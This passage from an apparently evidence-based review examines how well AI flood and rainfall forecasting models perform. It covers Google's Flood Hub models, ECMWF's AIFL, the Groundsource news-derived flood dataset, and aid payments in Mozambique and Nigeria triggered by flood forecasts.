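Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, adapted Google's evaluation code and applied it to 5,065 of the river basins. They changed two rules, so that the modelled flow had to cross the threshold from the measurements (500 in the example, not 400) and do so on the same day as the real river. They tested only nowcasts, which are not affected by errors in forecasting the weather several days ahead.

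Even when Li and colleagues left the model's own thresholds in place, the same-day rule alone lowered the median F1 for 5-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20.

There are too few of the rarer floods to score each river separately, so the researchers pooled them across all basins. The table gives the results under both sets of rules.

| | 10-year floods | 50-year floods | 100-year floods |
|---|---|---|---|
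| Floods missed, Google's rules | 66% | 79% | 86% |
| Wrong warnings, Google's rules | 68% | 79% | 83% |
| Floods missed, stricter rules | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Wrong warnings, stricter rules | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Under the stricter rules, then, recall was about 5% to 6%, and precision was 7%, 2% and 1%.

Li and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of warnings that were wrong. The term usually means the share of days without a flood that had a false warning, which is tiny here. About 260 basins had a 100-year flood. If each had only one, the model caught about 16 of them, and a precision of 1% implies around 1,600 warnings. Over some 50 million days of records, that is roughly one false 100-year alarm per gauge every 85 years. The estimate is rough, but it shows that 99% of a system's warnings can be wrong even when false alarms are very rare in any one town.

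The choice of rules also changes what users should do. The aid agency in the earlier example had a 10% threshold for paying out cash. It should pay out on a 10-year warning if 32% of such warnings are correct, as under Google's rules, but not if only 7% are.

Google's researchers do not appear to have published a reply, although Li and colleagues thank them for comments on an earlier draft. The critics softened their language a little between a conference abstract and the journal article. The abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models* (Razavi, Li and colleagues, 2025), described "multiple critical flaws" that inflate the model's skill. In the journal article, the critics accept that modelled thresholds can be legitimate in some contexts, but not for testing claims about real flood warnings.

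### Measured thresholds or the model's own

Li and colleagues argue that a flood should be defined by the river's threshold, not the model's. If the threshold for a 5-year flood is 500 in the river and 400 in the model, a forecast of 420 when the river reaches 510 misses the flood, even though it exceeds the model's threshold. Using the model's threshold can also count an accurate forecast as an error. If the river peaks at 450 and the model forecasts exactly 450, the evaluator records a false alarm because the forecast is above 400 but the river is below 500.

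In *AIFL*, the paper on their global model, ECMWF's researchers defend using a model's own thresholds because live systems on ungauged rivers have no others, and because these thresholds cancel a steady bias in the magnitude of predicted flows. Li and colleagues counter that a model has to prove itself on gauged rivers, where measured thresholds exist, before anyone trusts it on ungauged ones.

Both arguments are sound, but for different uses of the forecast. The model's own thresholds are the right test for a yes-or-no alert that means "unusually high for this river". If an engineer feeds the forecast flow into a flood map, or compares it with the flow an embankment can hold back, the forecast flow itself has to be accurate, and those thresholds don't test that.

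In January 2024, during Storm Henk, the river at Straimont in Belgium peaked at 56.5 cubic metres per second, just above the measured 5-year level of 55.1, so this was roughly a 5-year flood. AIFL's own 20-year level is about 30% lower than the measured 20-year level, and by that standard the same peak was a 20-year flood or worse. ECMWF's paper describes the event as a 1-in-5-year flood, while its public article on AIFL describes it as a 1-in-20-year flood. The model gave a clear signal six days ahead, so the alert was useful, but an official choosing between sandbags and an evacuation would still have received two very different accounts of the danger.

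ECMWF's researchers also scored AIFL using both the model's own thresholds and measured thresholds, always with same-day matching. For 5-year floods, the model's own thresholds gave a precision of 86% and a recall of 14%. Measured thresholds gave a precision of 37% and a recall of 35%, so neither rule was harsher on both measures.

These figures need caution. The paper elsewhere reports that the model's thresholds for 10- and 20-year floods average about 90% of the measured ones, so switching to the measured thresholds should have produced fewer warnings and lower recall. Recall rose instead. For 20-year floods, the paper gives a precision of 12% and a recall of zero, which is impossible in a single count, so the numbers are probably summaries over many gauges.

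The public article overstates the paper's results. It reports zero false alarms for all floods up to the 50-year level, but the paper gives a false alarm share of 14% to 16% for floods up to the 5-year level. For 10-year and rarer floods, the paper does give zero false alarms under the model's own thresholds, but it also gives a recall of zero. Most likely, AIFL issued no warnings of such floods at most gauges, so it had no false alarms there.

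A model's own thresholds also cancel its bias only if the bias stays the same. Developers usually calculate the thresholds by running the model on reconstructed past weather, but the live system runs on forecasts. If the forecasts are wetter than the reconstruction, the model will cross its thresholds too often. *AIFL* compares daily rainfall from the two sources and finds the largest mismatches in Africa and South America, where a test that uses only reconstructed weather may overstate how well the live system will do.

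### How late is a late flood?

Google's two-day window accepts flood predictions that are up to two days early or late. Li and colleagues object that a nowcast is useless if it dates a flood two days after the water came. That is true, but an early warning can still help. A family that moves its cattle on Monday for a flood that arrives on Wednesday loses very little. A better rule would probably accept early warnings but not late ones, and would depend on the river. On a large river that stays high for three weeks, a one-day error in when it crosses the flood threshold hardly matters. On a steep stream that rises and falls within hours, a flood two days after the predicted date may come from a different storm.

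Same-day matching can also count differences in record-keeping as forecast errors. The models forecast average flow over a day, and in global weather data the day starts at midnight Greenwich Mean Time. Gauge readers often use local time instead, so ECMWF's researchers give AIFL each station's time difference.

The dates may be a larger problem. Duku, in *Enhancing flood forecasting reliability in data-scarce regions* (2025), reports that Google's released flows are dated one day late, so the value dated Tuesday should be compared with Monday's measurement. Duku moved them back a day before scoring them. Li and colleagues do not mention this shift in their article, but they adapted Google's evaluation code, which may already make it. If it does not, a perfectly timed nowcast would have counted as a day late under the same-day rule. Both teams have released their code and data, so someone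 could check. Until then, the two-day results deserve more weight than the same-day ones.

Duku mainly set out to test another model, Bakaano-Hydro, which calculates how much rain runs off each square kilometre, routes the water downhill, and then uses a trained network to turn the result into river flow. Google's network works with averages over the whole catchment. Duku compared the models at 470 gauges in Africa and South America, using measured thresholds. Bakaano-Hydro, scored on same-day matches, did as well as or better than Google's model and GloFAS, which were allowed a wider time window.

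The comparison provides little evidence of how well Bakaano-Hydro works on rivers without gauges, because Duku trained it on flow records from gauges across the same two continents, including the rivers in the test. The training data also covered 28 of the 35 test years. The weather data ended in 2016, so the model could not have run live in that form. Tracking where rain falls in a large catchment is sensible, but the method needs a test on rivers withheld from training.

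### The largest floods

Precision is low for rare floods partly because even a skilful model can raise more false alarms than hits when the event almost never happens. But rarity doesn't explain why recall is so low that a model misses 94% of 100-year floods. The likely causes are the errors in size and timing that the stricter rules expose.

With about 16 of 260 floods caught, the true recall could be anywhere between about 4% and 10%, allowing for chance. The range would be wider if several of the floods came from the same storms. Even 10% would be poor, so the small number of events does little to excuse the result.

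The small number of events makes the thresholds themselves doubtful. Google's records average about 27 years per gauge, so around a quarter of the basins should have had a true 100-year flood, but only about one in twenty had a flood above the calculated 100-year level. The largest flood in a short record probably pulls the fitted curve upwards, which makes the calculated level too high. *Hapi* also shows how unstable such tests are. In its results for 200- and 500-year floods across the United States, the best one-day forecast came from assuming that the flow would not change. The paper attributes this to the tiny number of events, typically two or fewer at each location.

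A model that misses a 100-year flood in these tests might still have triggered a warning. If it forecasts a 60-year flood and a 100-year flood arrives, the test counts a miss, even though any alert set at the 5-year level would have gone out. Li and colleagues argue that the size of the flood matters for deciding whom to evacuate first and where to send emergency crews, and that some plans, such as Zambia's for floods, use 20-year triggers. That is a good reason to score rare floods, but the most useful figure for public alerts would be the share of 100-year floods for which the model at least crossed its ordinary alert level. Neither team includes this figure in its main results.

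The strongest evidence against the claim of reliability is therefore the 10-year result under Google's own rules. The dispute over thresholds and timing does not affect this result, and 10-year floods are common enough to matter. In nowcasts, the model missed two-thirds of these floods, and two-thirds of its warnings were false. Under the cost-loss rule, people who can take a cheap precaution can tolerate that many false alarms. The missed floods are harder to accept because people who rely on the system get no chance to act.

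### Better than which alternative?

Li and colleagues confirm that Google's model outperforms GloFAS under both kinds of threshold. Stricter scoring lowered both models' scores, so their ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

Critics argue that GloFAS is too weak a benchmark, because many countries use regional or national models that forecasters have tuned to local rivers, dams and climate. Forecasts are harder still to beat when people correct the model output. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*, a news report on a study in *Geophysical Research Letters*, says machine-learning models could not yet outperform forecasts overseen by human experts, especially for extreme floods several days ahead.

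How much Google's improvement over GloFAS matters depends on what a country already has. The global tests don't show whether Google's model is better than a country's own tuned model. For a service with no river model, the alternative may well be GloFAS or nothing, so a better global model is a real gain. But beating GloFAS does not make a model good enough to send alerts to phones without anyone checking them.

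### Version 2 and the missing flood scores

Google has since replaced the model with version 2, which now produces Flood Hub's river forecasts. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the new version. Version 2 has a new network design, was trained on data from far more gauges, and uses additional weather forecasts from GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind.

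The model's main score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares its squared errors with those of a forecast that always gives the river's average flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one that is no better than that forecast scores 0. The test covers about 1,220 basins from 2016 to 2023. The table gives the median efficiency for forecasts seven days ahead.

| | Gauged basins | Ungauged basins |
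|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Version 2 without GraphCast | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Version 1 also scored 0.37 in ungauged basins. All of the improvement there came from the better weather forecasts. The new design and extra training gauges made no measurable difference.

In gauged basins, version 2's forecasts six days ahead were as good as version 1's nowcasts, but in ungauged basins this was true only one day ahead. A low-capacity state with few gauges is therefore likely to gain closer to one day of lead time than six.

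Version 2 also improved less in ungauged basins with more lakes and reservoirs. This is plausible because a network trained on a river's own records may learn some of how its dams are operated, but an ungauged river has no such records.

Some of the gain in gauged basins may come from having the rivers' records rather than from the model. In the journal's open review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), the hydrologist Dai Yamazaki asks whether some rivers were ungauged for version 1 and gauged for version 2. The tests for ungauged rivers also differed, with ten rounds of withheld gauges for version 1 and a single withheld group for version 2.

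The more serious gap is that Cohen and colleagues report no scores for threshold crossings, whereas Nearing and colleagues had counted hits, false alarms and misses for version 1. Yamazaki and another reviewer, Wenzhong Li, asked for flood-specific scores or at least a clear statement of the limitation. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, two hydrologists in Vienna, made the same point in a public comment. Google's researchers had not replied in the review by early November 2026.

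A model can have a high efficiency and still miss floods. If a model times every rise and fall perfectly but captures only 80% of each departure from the average flow, its errors are 20% of the river's variation, or 4% when squared, so its efficiency is 0.96. If the river averages 100 cubic metres per second and floods at 500, this model forecasts only 420 when the flood begins. It doesn't forecast 500 until the real flow is 600, so it misses every flood that peaks below 600.

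Version 2 shows some of this tendency. Cohen and colleagues found that GraphCast improves the timing of the forecasts but makes the flows vary less, and that the effect grows with lead time. Konold and Schulz point out that this implies version 2 underestimates peaks at the lead times where it has its greatest advantage. The model's own thresholds would only partly correct this, because if a system uses one set of thresholds for all lead times, a flattened forecast seven days ahead will cross them less often than a nowcast of the same flood.

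Version 2 predicts a full distribution of possible flows for each day, which a user with a particular cost-loss ratio needs. But Cohen and colleagues evaluate only the mean of that distribution, so their test does not show whether the probabilities are calibrated. Wenzhong Li asked for a check of how often the measured flow falls within the predicted range.

Other researchers could now do much of this work, because Google has published its training code and an archive of past simulations and forecasts for more than a million locations. In *The next chapter in flood resilience*, Nearing and Cohen present the code as something national services can build into their own work.

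### From a river record to a warning

Tests on past floods can only use rivers with records, which are not a representative sample. Only a few per cent of the world's catchments have gauges, and Nearing and colleagues found that richer countries publish far more flow data. The sample is also shrinking. ECMWF's researchers had 18,588 usable stations for training the AIFL model, but only 2,003 had continuous records for the test years 2021 to 2024, and these were mostly on larger rivers. AIFL's median score was lowest in Africa.

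Withholding gauges from training helps, but a randomly withheld gauge may have a neighbour on the same river that is still in the training data. This makes the test easier than forecasting in a country with no gauges for hundreds of kilometres. Nearing and colleagues therefore also ran tests that withheld whole river systems, climate zones and continents, although their headline results come from the random split.

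The researchers also tried to predict from maps and climate data where the model would do well. They correctly predicted whether its score on a river would be above or below average about 73% of the time. Predicting which of the two global models would do better was much harder. Where GloFAS was better, their method picked Google's model in 70% of cases. A forecaster on an unmeasured river therefore cannot rely on a map of the catchment to choose between the two models when they disagree.

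Without a gauge, researchers can end up comparing one model with another. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* (2026) tested how well other methods reproduced flows from GloFAS for Babahoyo, a flood-prone city in Ecuador, because the researchers could not obtain a continuous local flow record. They state that this is different from showing skill on the physical river.

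Even on a well-measured river, these tests measure flow, not flooding. Liu, Wortmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Global estimation of bankfull river discharge reveals distinct flood recurrences* that the flow that fills a river to its banks recurs at different intervals in different climates. A hit at the 2-year level may therefore mean water in the streets in one country and a full channel in another. Wenzhong Li notes in the review that Google's operational system also checks incoming data, forecasts water levels, maps the flooded area and sends alerts, but the test of version 2 covers only the forecast of daily flow. Daily averages also smooth out the peak on small rivers that rise and fall within hours.

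A test on past records can show that the modelled flow crossed a set level on a certain date, but not that anyone received a warning. Whether the live system would have sent an alert that day also depends on its data feeds, the version in use, and the alert threshold that somebody had chosen. Checking this requires a record of every warning as the system issued it and local reports of what happened next. Nearing and colleagues call archiving past forecasts an important first step.

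## Rainfall and flash-flood models where few measurements exist

Researchers can test river models against gauge records, but flash floods mostly happen away from river gauges, often in city streets. They typically begin within six hours of heavy rain, so a warning a day ahead has to rely on a rain forecast. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) reports that WMO attributes about 85% of flood deaths, more than 5,000 a year, to flash floods.

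### Why tropical storms are hard to forecast

Much of Africa's rain comes from convective storms, in which warm, moist air rises quickly and drops its water over a small area. The processes that drive these storms work at scales of about 4 kilometres. Global AI weather models, with grid squares about 25 kilometres wide, are too coarse to represent individual storms properly, and so is ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, at 9 kilometres.

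Sparse measurements cause errors in two ways. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, and that estimate is poor where there are few stations. AI models also learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model, and the reanalysis most of them use misrepresents African rainfall. An AI model that runs without a supercomputer therefore still depends on weather stations.

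Training that penalises squared error pulls storm forecasts towards the average, as it does river forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 80 millimetres on one of ten towns, and nothing in the data indicates which. The model minimises its expected squared error by forecasting 8 millimetres for all ten, which gives a total of 5,760. Picking one town at random and forecasting 80 millimetres there and none elsewhere would give an average total of 11,520, because a wrong pick produces an error both in the town picked and in the town where the rain falls. The model therefore doesn't forecast heavy rain for any town, although one of them is certain to get it.

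*MAUSAM* (2025), a test of AI weather models on the 2022 South Asian monsoon, found that every model forecast too few days with more than 50 millimetres of rain and too much light to moderate rain across four Indian regions with different climates. The models also produce a forecast only every six hours, so they miss many short bursts. The test was possible because India's weather service had the rainfall observations.

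### AI rainfall forecasts over Africa

*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test for Africa. It compares the IFS with three Google DeepMind models, using forecasts from 2020 to 2025. GraphCast gives a single forecast, while GenCast and the Functional Generative Network (FGN) give ensembles. Africa has too few rain gauges for a direct check, so the paper compares the forecasts with IMERG, RFEv2 and CHIRPS, which blend satellite estimates with the available gauge readings.

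To compare single forecasts with ensembles, they converted each model's output into calibrated probabilities, using what the satellite data showed on other occasions when the model forecast a similar amount in the same climate zone. For example, a forecast of 10 millimetres might become a 40% chance of no rain and a 15% chance of more than 20 millimetres (invented figures). They derived the conversion from some years and tested it on others.

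The metric was the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the amount of rain that fell. Lower scores are better. The simple baseline was climatology, a forecast based only on the usual rainfall for the place and season.

In areas and months that average at least a millimetre of rain a day, the AI models beat the IFS on all three datasets. From June to September, West Africa's main rainy season, the IFS beat climatology only up to five to seven days ahead. The AI models did so up to about seven days ahead on two datasets and further ahead on IMERG. Above 2,000 metres, the AI models' advantage mostly disappeared. In dry areas, every model did worse than climatology when scored against CHIRPS, perhaps because CHIRPS records zero rain wherever the long-term average is zero.

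The gains over the IFS varied by region. These figures use IMERG, the most favourable of the three datasets, for 2024 and 2025.

| Area | Improvement over the IFS |
|---|---|
| Congo Basin | 3–5% in all seasons and at all lead times |
| Eastern and southern Africa, October to May | 7–10% |
| Around Cameroon and Gabon, June to September | more than 15% one day ahead, falling to 2–5% |
| Sahel (October to May), Ethiopian Highlands (June to September) | slightly worse, mostly within chance |

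The headline median gain of about 5% covers only grid squares where the difference was statistically significant, so the typical gain across the continent is probably smaller. On CHIRPS, only about a quarter of squares passed that test even at short lead times, and about a tenth would pass by chance.

The scores also combine all amounts of rain. In wet areas the average gain over the IFS was at most about 0.007 millimetres an hour, less than 0.2 millimetres a day. A city engineer can't tell from these scores whether a model will forecast a 100-millimetre storm. Nath and colleagues expect the gains to hold for heavy rain, but they did not test this and recommend a separate study. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the work but had no role in its design or publication.

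The scores apply to corrected forecasts, so a national service that passes on raw output won't get the same quality. Such corrections are feasible, and *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) describes a system that already makes them every day.

### Weather beyond the training record

Tests of AI models on record-breaking weather have reached opposite conclusions. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, which found that AI models underestimated how many heat, cold and wind records were broken and by how much.

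Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, trace much of the disagreement to scoring. They compared how well three AI models that give single forecasts and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted record-breaking weather in 2022. The AI models' errors were mostly misses, while the physics model's were mostly false alarms. Scoring only the occasions when a record fell ignores false alarms, and the physics model does better. When the researchers scored every occasion, the AI models generally did better.

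One of the scores that covers every occasion penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. In the cost-loss model, acting unnecessarily wastes C, and failing to act loses L − C more than acting would have. If C is three times L − C, the cost-loss ratio (C/L) is 75%, far above the ratios below 13% that Richardson listed. A household with a cheap precaution would want misses penalized more heavily than false alarms.

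Biegert and colleagues also found that the models differed mainly in calibration and much less in their ability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. A forecaster with data on past local forecasts and outcomes could therefore correct much of an AI model's tendency to miss record-breaking events by lowering the alert threshold.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four newer AI ensemble models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every lead time from two to ten days, although their advantage on wind shrank for the most extreme records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that such models missed far fewer heat records than the IFS. The claim that AI models can't forecast unprecedented weather no longer holds for heat and cold.

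None of these studies of records tested rainfall. Van Velthoven and colleagues used grid squares about 165 kilometres wide at the equator, which suit heatwaves but would average out a thunderstorm. When they repeated tests of single-forecast models against a different reference dataset, the ranking could reverse. This problem is especially likely for rainfall over Africa, where the reference datasets disagree.

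### A flood record made from news reports

A flash-flood model needs a list of past floods to learn from, and no instrument network records them worldwide. Google built such a list from news articles. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how its software extracts the text of articles about flooding in 80 languages and translates it into English. Gemini, Google's language model, then separates reports of real floods from articles about warnings, policy or general risk. It works out dates from phrases such as "last Tuesday" and identifies the neighbourhood or street, which the software matches to an area on a map.

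The result, Groundsource, lists 2.6 million floods in more than 150 countries since 2000. In manual reviews, 60% of the records had the right place and time, and 82% were accurate enough to be useful, for example with the correct district or a date within a day of the peak. Groundsource includes 85% to 100% of the severe floods that GDACS, a disaster alert service of the UN and the European Commission, listed between 2020 and 2026.

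A flood enters the dataset only if somebody wrote about it online. In a conference abstract on an earlier version of *Groundsource*, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge biases towards recent years, populous places and places with more news coverage. In *Dissecting Groundsource*, an independent analysis published under a username, rdjarbeng (2026) sorted the records by their coordinates and counted about 590,000 in Europe and 111,000 in Africa, which has 4.2% of the total. Africa has about twice Europe's population, so Europe has roughly ten times as many records per person. Differences in flood frequency are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

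Local radio, the main source of news in much of rural Africa, leaves no text to search. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) found a similar bias in German news about landslides, which over-represented Europe and high-income countries and under-represented South-East Asia compared with disaster databases. German newspapers would favour nearby countries, so a dataset in 80 languages won't necessarily have a bias of the same size, but the direction is probably the same.

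The dataset doesn't link each flood to the article it was recorded from, as rdjarbeng points out, so a forecaster in Malawi or Niger who doubts a record can't look up the report.

### Google's urban flash-flood model

Google trained a long short-term memory network on Groundsource and began publishing its forecasts on Flood Hub in March 2026. The model uses the past week's weather, a forecast for the next 24 hours and fixed descriptions of each place, such as its terrain, soil and degree of urbanisation. It estimates the probability of a flash flood within a day for each 20-by-20-kilometre square, but does not estimate river flow.

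The forecasts cover only squares with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, or roughly 40,000 people per square. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* attributes this limit to the dataset, because news reports are denser where more people live. A village in a steep, thinly populated valley gets no forecast from this model, even if its stream is dangerous. The model also does not cover floods from failed dams or levees.

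A good model can look bad where newspapers report few floods. Suppose the system sends 100 alerts in each of two cities, and floods follow 50 of the alerts in each. If newspapers report 90% of the floods in one city and 20% in the other, the measured precision is 45% in the first and 10% in the second, although the true precision is 50% in both.

Missing reports may also bias the model, because an unreported flood enters the training data as a day without one. The network could then predict lower flood probabilities after the same heavy rain in places with few newspapers. Its missed events there would be hard to detect, because the floods needed to check its forecasts would also go unreported.

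Google's researchers manually audited 100 alerts per continent to confirm that measured precision was too low. They found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, but didn't say how many in their announcement. This supports the claim that true precision is higher than measured, but the sample is too small to show how much higher in any one country. In Africa, 100 alerts across 54 countries average fewer than two per country. Auditors also need some record of a flood, so an alert for a flood that left no record would still count as a false alarm.

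The researchers calculated recall using the larger floods in GDACS. The announcement shows precision and recall by country on coloured maps whose scale stops at 50%, and its text gives no regional percentages. According to Zlydenko and Cohen, performance in South America and South-East Asia matches that in the richest countries. Many African countries have no recall estimate because the researchers left out countries with fewer than ten GDACS floods.

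The announcement gives percentages only for the US National Weather Service, whose flash-flood warnings, scored in the same way, had a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. Zlydenko and Cohen write that Google's model gets similar results in many of the countries that flood most often. If so, the model misses nearly four in five of the large floods there. The US figures show how hard the task is, but the researchers had to convert the warnings to 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour windows, a format the US service didn't design them for.

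### A WhatsApp service with no local test

A small team can now afford to launch a national weather service that runs on an AI model. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026) describes one that began in South Africa in February 2026, weeks after floods killed 200 to 300 people across the region. The service runs NVIDIA's Atlas weather model on one rented processor and turns the forecasts into conversational WhatsApp messages. Computing costs $1,430 to $1,730 a month, before message fees.

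Ndlovu gives detailed engineering measurements of the system, including its cost, data download time and response time to users, which is under 200 milliseconds. The paper reports no comparison with South African rain gauges or past floods. It lists checking the system against local observations and combining several models to estimate uncertainty as future work.

Ndlovu's case for accuracy relies on results from other models. GraphCast beat ECMWF's main model on 99.7% of the tropospheric variables tested, GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of targets, and Atlas beat GenCast on some benchmarks. These results give good reason to expect competent forecasts of pressure and temperature, but they don't show how often Atlas correctly predicts extreme rain in Limpopo. The service has no model of rivers or drains, and infers flood risk from forecast rain, moisture and pressure.

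In Ndlovu's example, the system advises a user to postpone a trip to Kruger Park because the flood risk is "pretty high". A traveller can follow that advice with little inconvenience, even without a probability. Ndlovu also considers the forecasts sufficient for deciding whether to evacuate, but a false alarm is far more disruptive there, and an official needs to know how likely the flood is.

The paper acknowledges that false alarms can erode trust and that local agencies should help set the system's sensitivity. Its guide for copying the system elsewhere allows eight hours for testing and validation. It lists servers, database access and translation as the technical requirements for expanding to neighbours such as Mozambique and Malawi, though a later passage adds that a regional roll-out would need validation with partners.

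Ndlovu's own account of the January floods weakens the case for an untested forecast, because the South African Weather Service had issued its highest alert and the failures were in getting people to act on it. WhatsApp could carry the national service's warnings just as easily. The team could also do a basic check of Atlas with little effort by running it on past storms, for which the input data are public, and comparing its rainfall with gauge readings.

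### Seventy-seven dates in Bangladesh

*HaorFloodAlert*, the system for Bangladesh's haor wetlands, had a local test before its live run. The wetlands cover about 8,000 square kilometres but have fewer than twelve working gauges, and three of the nearest upstream gauges were out of order during the 2017 flash flood. The system instead uses satellite radar, which can detect water through cloud, along with rainfall, soil moisture and modelled river flow.

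The model's developers tested it on 77 dates between 2014 and 2024, 32 of which had floods. For each date, they trained the model on the other 76 and then predicted whether there was a flood. The model caught 29 floods, missed three and raised four false alarms. It was right on 90.9% of dates, compared with 75.3% for a simple rule based on rainfall.

The result is useful, but with only 32 floods the true recall could be from about 75% to 98%. When the developers trained on only 60% of the dates and tested on the rest, accuracy fell to about 81%. They rejected a neural network that had scored 100% on an earlier set of dates, because they concluded it had memorised the data.

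The precision figure should be treated with more caution, because floods occurred on 42% of the test dates but are much rarer in an ordinary season. The second column below applies the same error rates to a hypothetical 90-day season with five flood days.

| | Test dates | 90-day season |
|---|---|---|
| Flood days | 32 | 5 |
| Floods caught | 29 | 4.5 |
| Dry days | 45 | 85 |
| False alarms | 4 | 7.6 |
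| Precision | 88% | 37% |

Farmers' experience would probably be closer to the second column, if the 45 dry dates resemble ordinary dry days. A precision of 37% could still justify moving tools or livestock, but it would not obviously justify harvesting rice early, which is a costly result of a false alert according to the paper.

The tested rule also differs from the live one. In the test, a probability of 50% or more counted as a flood forecast. The live system can add up to 30 percentage points when modelled river flow is high or risk has been rising, and it sends text messages at 40% or above. A day that the tested model rated at 10% could therefore trigger a message. The developers made these adjustments by judgement, and their published error rates don't reflect them.

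The ten-day live run in May and June 2026 came after the main danger period for the rice crop, which ripens in March and April. The developers call the run a short pilot and plan a 12-month field trial in one subdistrict. They also recommend that people review borderline cases and that alerts be lifted cautiously.

### Unknown is different from high

Under the cost-loss rule, a household with a cheap precaution can use alerts that are mostly false, provided somebody knows roughly how many are. If nobody knows, users cannot tell whether an alert meets their own threshold for acting, even if the alerts are excellent.

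Even a short record narrows the range. If a service logs 20 alerts and finds that floods followed five, the true precision is probably between about 9% and 49%. That range is wide, but it justifies a precaution that costs 5% of the possible loss, and it rules out treating an alert as near-certain. A service could build such a log by telephoning a district officer the day after each alert, and Nath and colleagues recommend routine checks of live forecasts within national services for a similar reason. The log would also avoid a problem with testing on past data, which may already be in a model's training data because developers keep adding recent years.

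A log of alerts can be used to count false alarms but not missed events, because no one follows up with districts that received no alert. Finding missed events requires reports collected independently of the model, from clinics, road crews, radio stations or volunteers with rain gauges. Without them, having no recorded misses doesn't show that a country's system works well. Satellite radar can help detect floods that last for days, as in the haor wetlands, but a flash flood may drain away before the satellite passes.

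## Field reports: aid payments triggered by flood forecasts

An aid agency that pays people because of a flood forecast has a date, a list of villages and a budget to account for, so its staff have good reason to find out whether the flood came, whereas nobody has to check after a phone alert. Agencies pay in advance because a warning alone is often not enough. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) describes Nigerian families who know a flood is coming but can't do what is needed in time.

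### Mozambique, March 2023

GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones. Before the storm season, it registered families in 22 villages in Mozambique, mostly in Nhamatanda district. It chose the villages using flood history, poverty maps, satellite data and visits. In March 2023, Cyclone Freddy approached the country for the second time, and Google's model forecast that rivers in the area would rise to dangerous levels. Three days before the forecast rise, GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 of the villages, about $941,000 in all.

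Those 11 villages did not flood severely, but some nearby villages that GiveDirectly had not enrolled did flood. One storm therefore produced both a false alarm and a missed event. The 11 villages count as one false alarm, not 11, because their forecasts all depended on the same storm.

GiveDirectly's own account points to several causes. Payments depended on a single trigger, the forecast river level. Heavy rain also causes flash floods away from rivers, and slight differences in terrain can mean that one village floods and the next does not. The model could be checked only against 50 years of government river-level readings, which can show whether a model predicts the height of a river but not whether a village floods at that height.

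GiveDirectly doesn't report how high the rivers rose, so it's unclear whether Google's forecast was wrong or the rivers rose as forecast without reaching the houses. The fix would be a better model in the first case and a better local danger level in the second.

The fixed enrolment area was a separate problem. Staff had better information than the trigger used and could tell that the cyclone would probably hit hardest far to the north, but they could pay only people they had already registered, and the budget had covered only a small area. GiveDirectly could enrol people by phone as a storm approaches, but so few people in rural Mozambique have a SIM card that this would probably exclude the poorest half of affected families. Registering more villages in person would cost more and leave less money for payments.

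GiveDirectly lists INGD, Mozambique's national disaster agency, as a partner, but its account doesn't mention checking the forecast with any Mozambican agency before sending the payments. The country's own warning system was working. UNDRR's *Cyclone Freddy puts Mozambique's early warning system to the test* describes community radio stations and cars with megaphones telling people to move to higher ground days before the first landfall in February, so villages that missed a payment may still have been warned.

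GiveDirectly replies that the money still helped. It follows a "no regrets" principle, under which any cash for people in extreme poverty does good. Ninety percent of the recipients had also been through a significant flood in the previous year.

The reply is convincing about the recipients, but it doesn't justify the trigger. The forecast is useful only if money does more good just before a flood; otherwise an agency could pay on a fixed date. These villages had no severe flood to prepare for. The reply also leaves out the villages that did flood, where $941,000 would probably have done more good.

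Even a correct forecast might have come too late, since residents said afterwards that they needed more than several days' notice to use the money fully. GiveDirectly planned to pay four to five days ahead in future, add more predictors and local data to the trigger, and cover a larger area.

### Kogi State, 2022 and 2024

In Nigeria's Kogi State, GiveDirectly's first scheme enrolled people in 65 villages in September 2022 and planned to pay them when a major flood began, rather than beforehand. The worst floods in a decade followed in October. More than 6,000 families received money two weeks after the expected flooding, according to the International Rescue Committee (2024), an aid organisation that works on similar schemes.

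GiveDirectly changed the trigger for 2024, according to its *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025). JBA Global Resilience, a hydrology firm, turned forecasts from Google's Flood Hub into maps of the land that would flood. A payment became due when the forecast flood covered 20% of a community's area. Flooded area reflects the damage people suffer more closely than river height does. The trigger also applied to areas up to ten times smaller than the local government areas that most schemes use.

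Staff compared the forecasts each day with residents' observations of the water. GiveDirectly credits the residents with helping it catch early floods that the model alone might have missed. Local evidence could therefore bring a payment forward as well as hold one back.

GiveDirectly sent $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October. The flood peaked on 21 October, and all 53 communities in the scheme flooded that month. Another 1,400 people received their money on 24 October, three days after the peak, because GiveDirectly had paused payments in two wards to resolve identity problems. According to the article's summary, however, more than 4,600 people received money before the peak.

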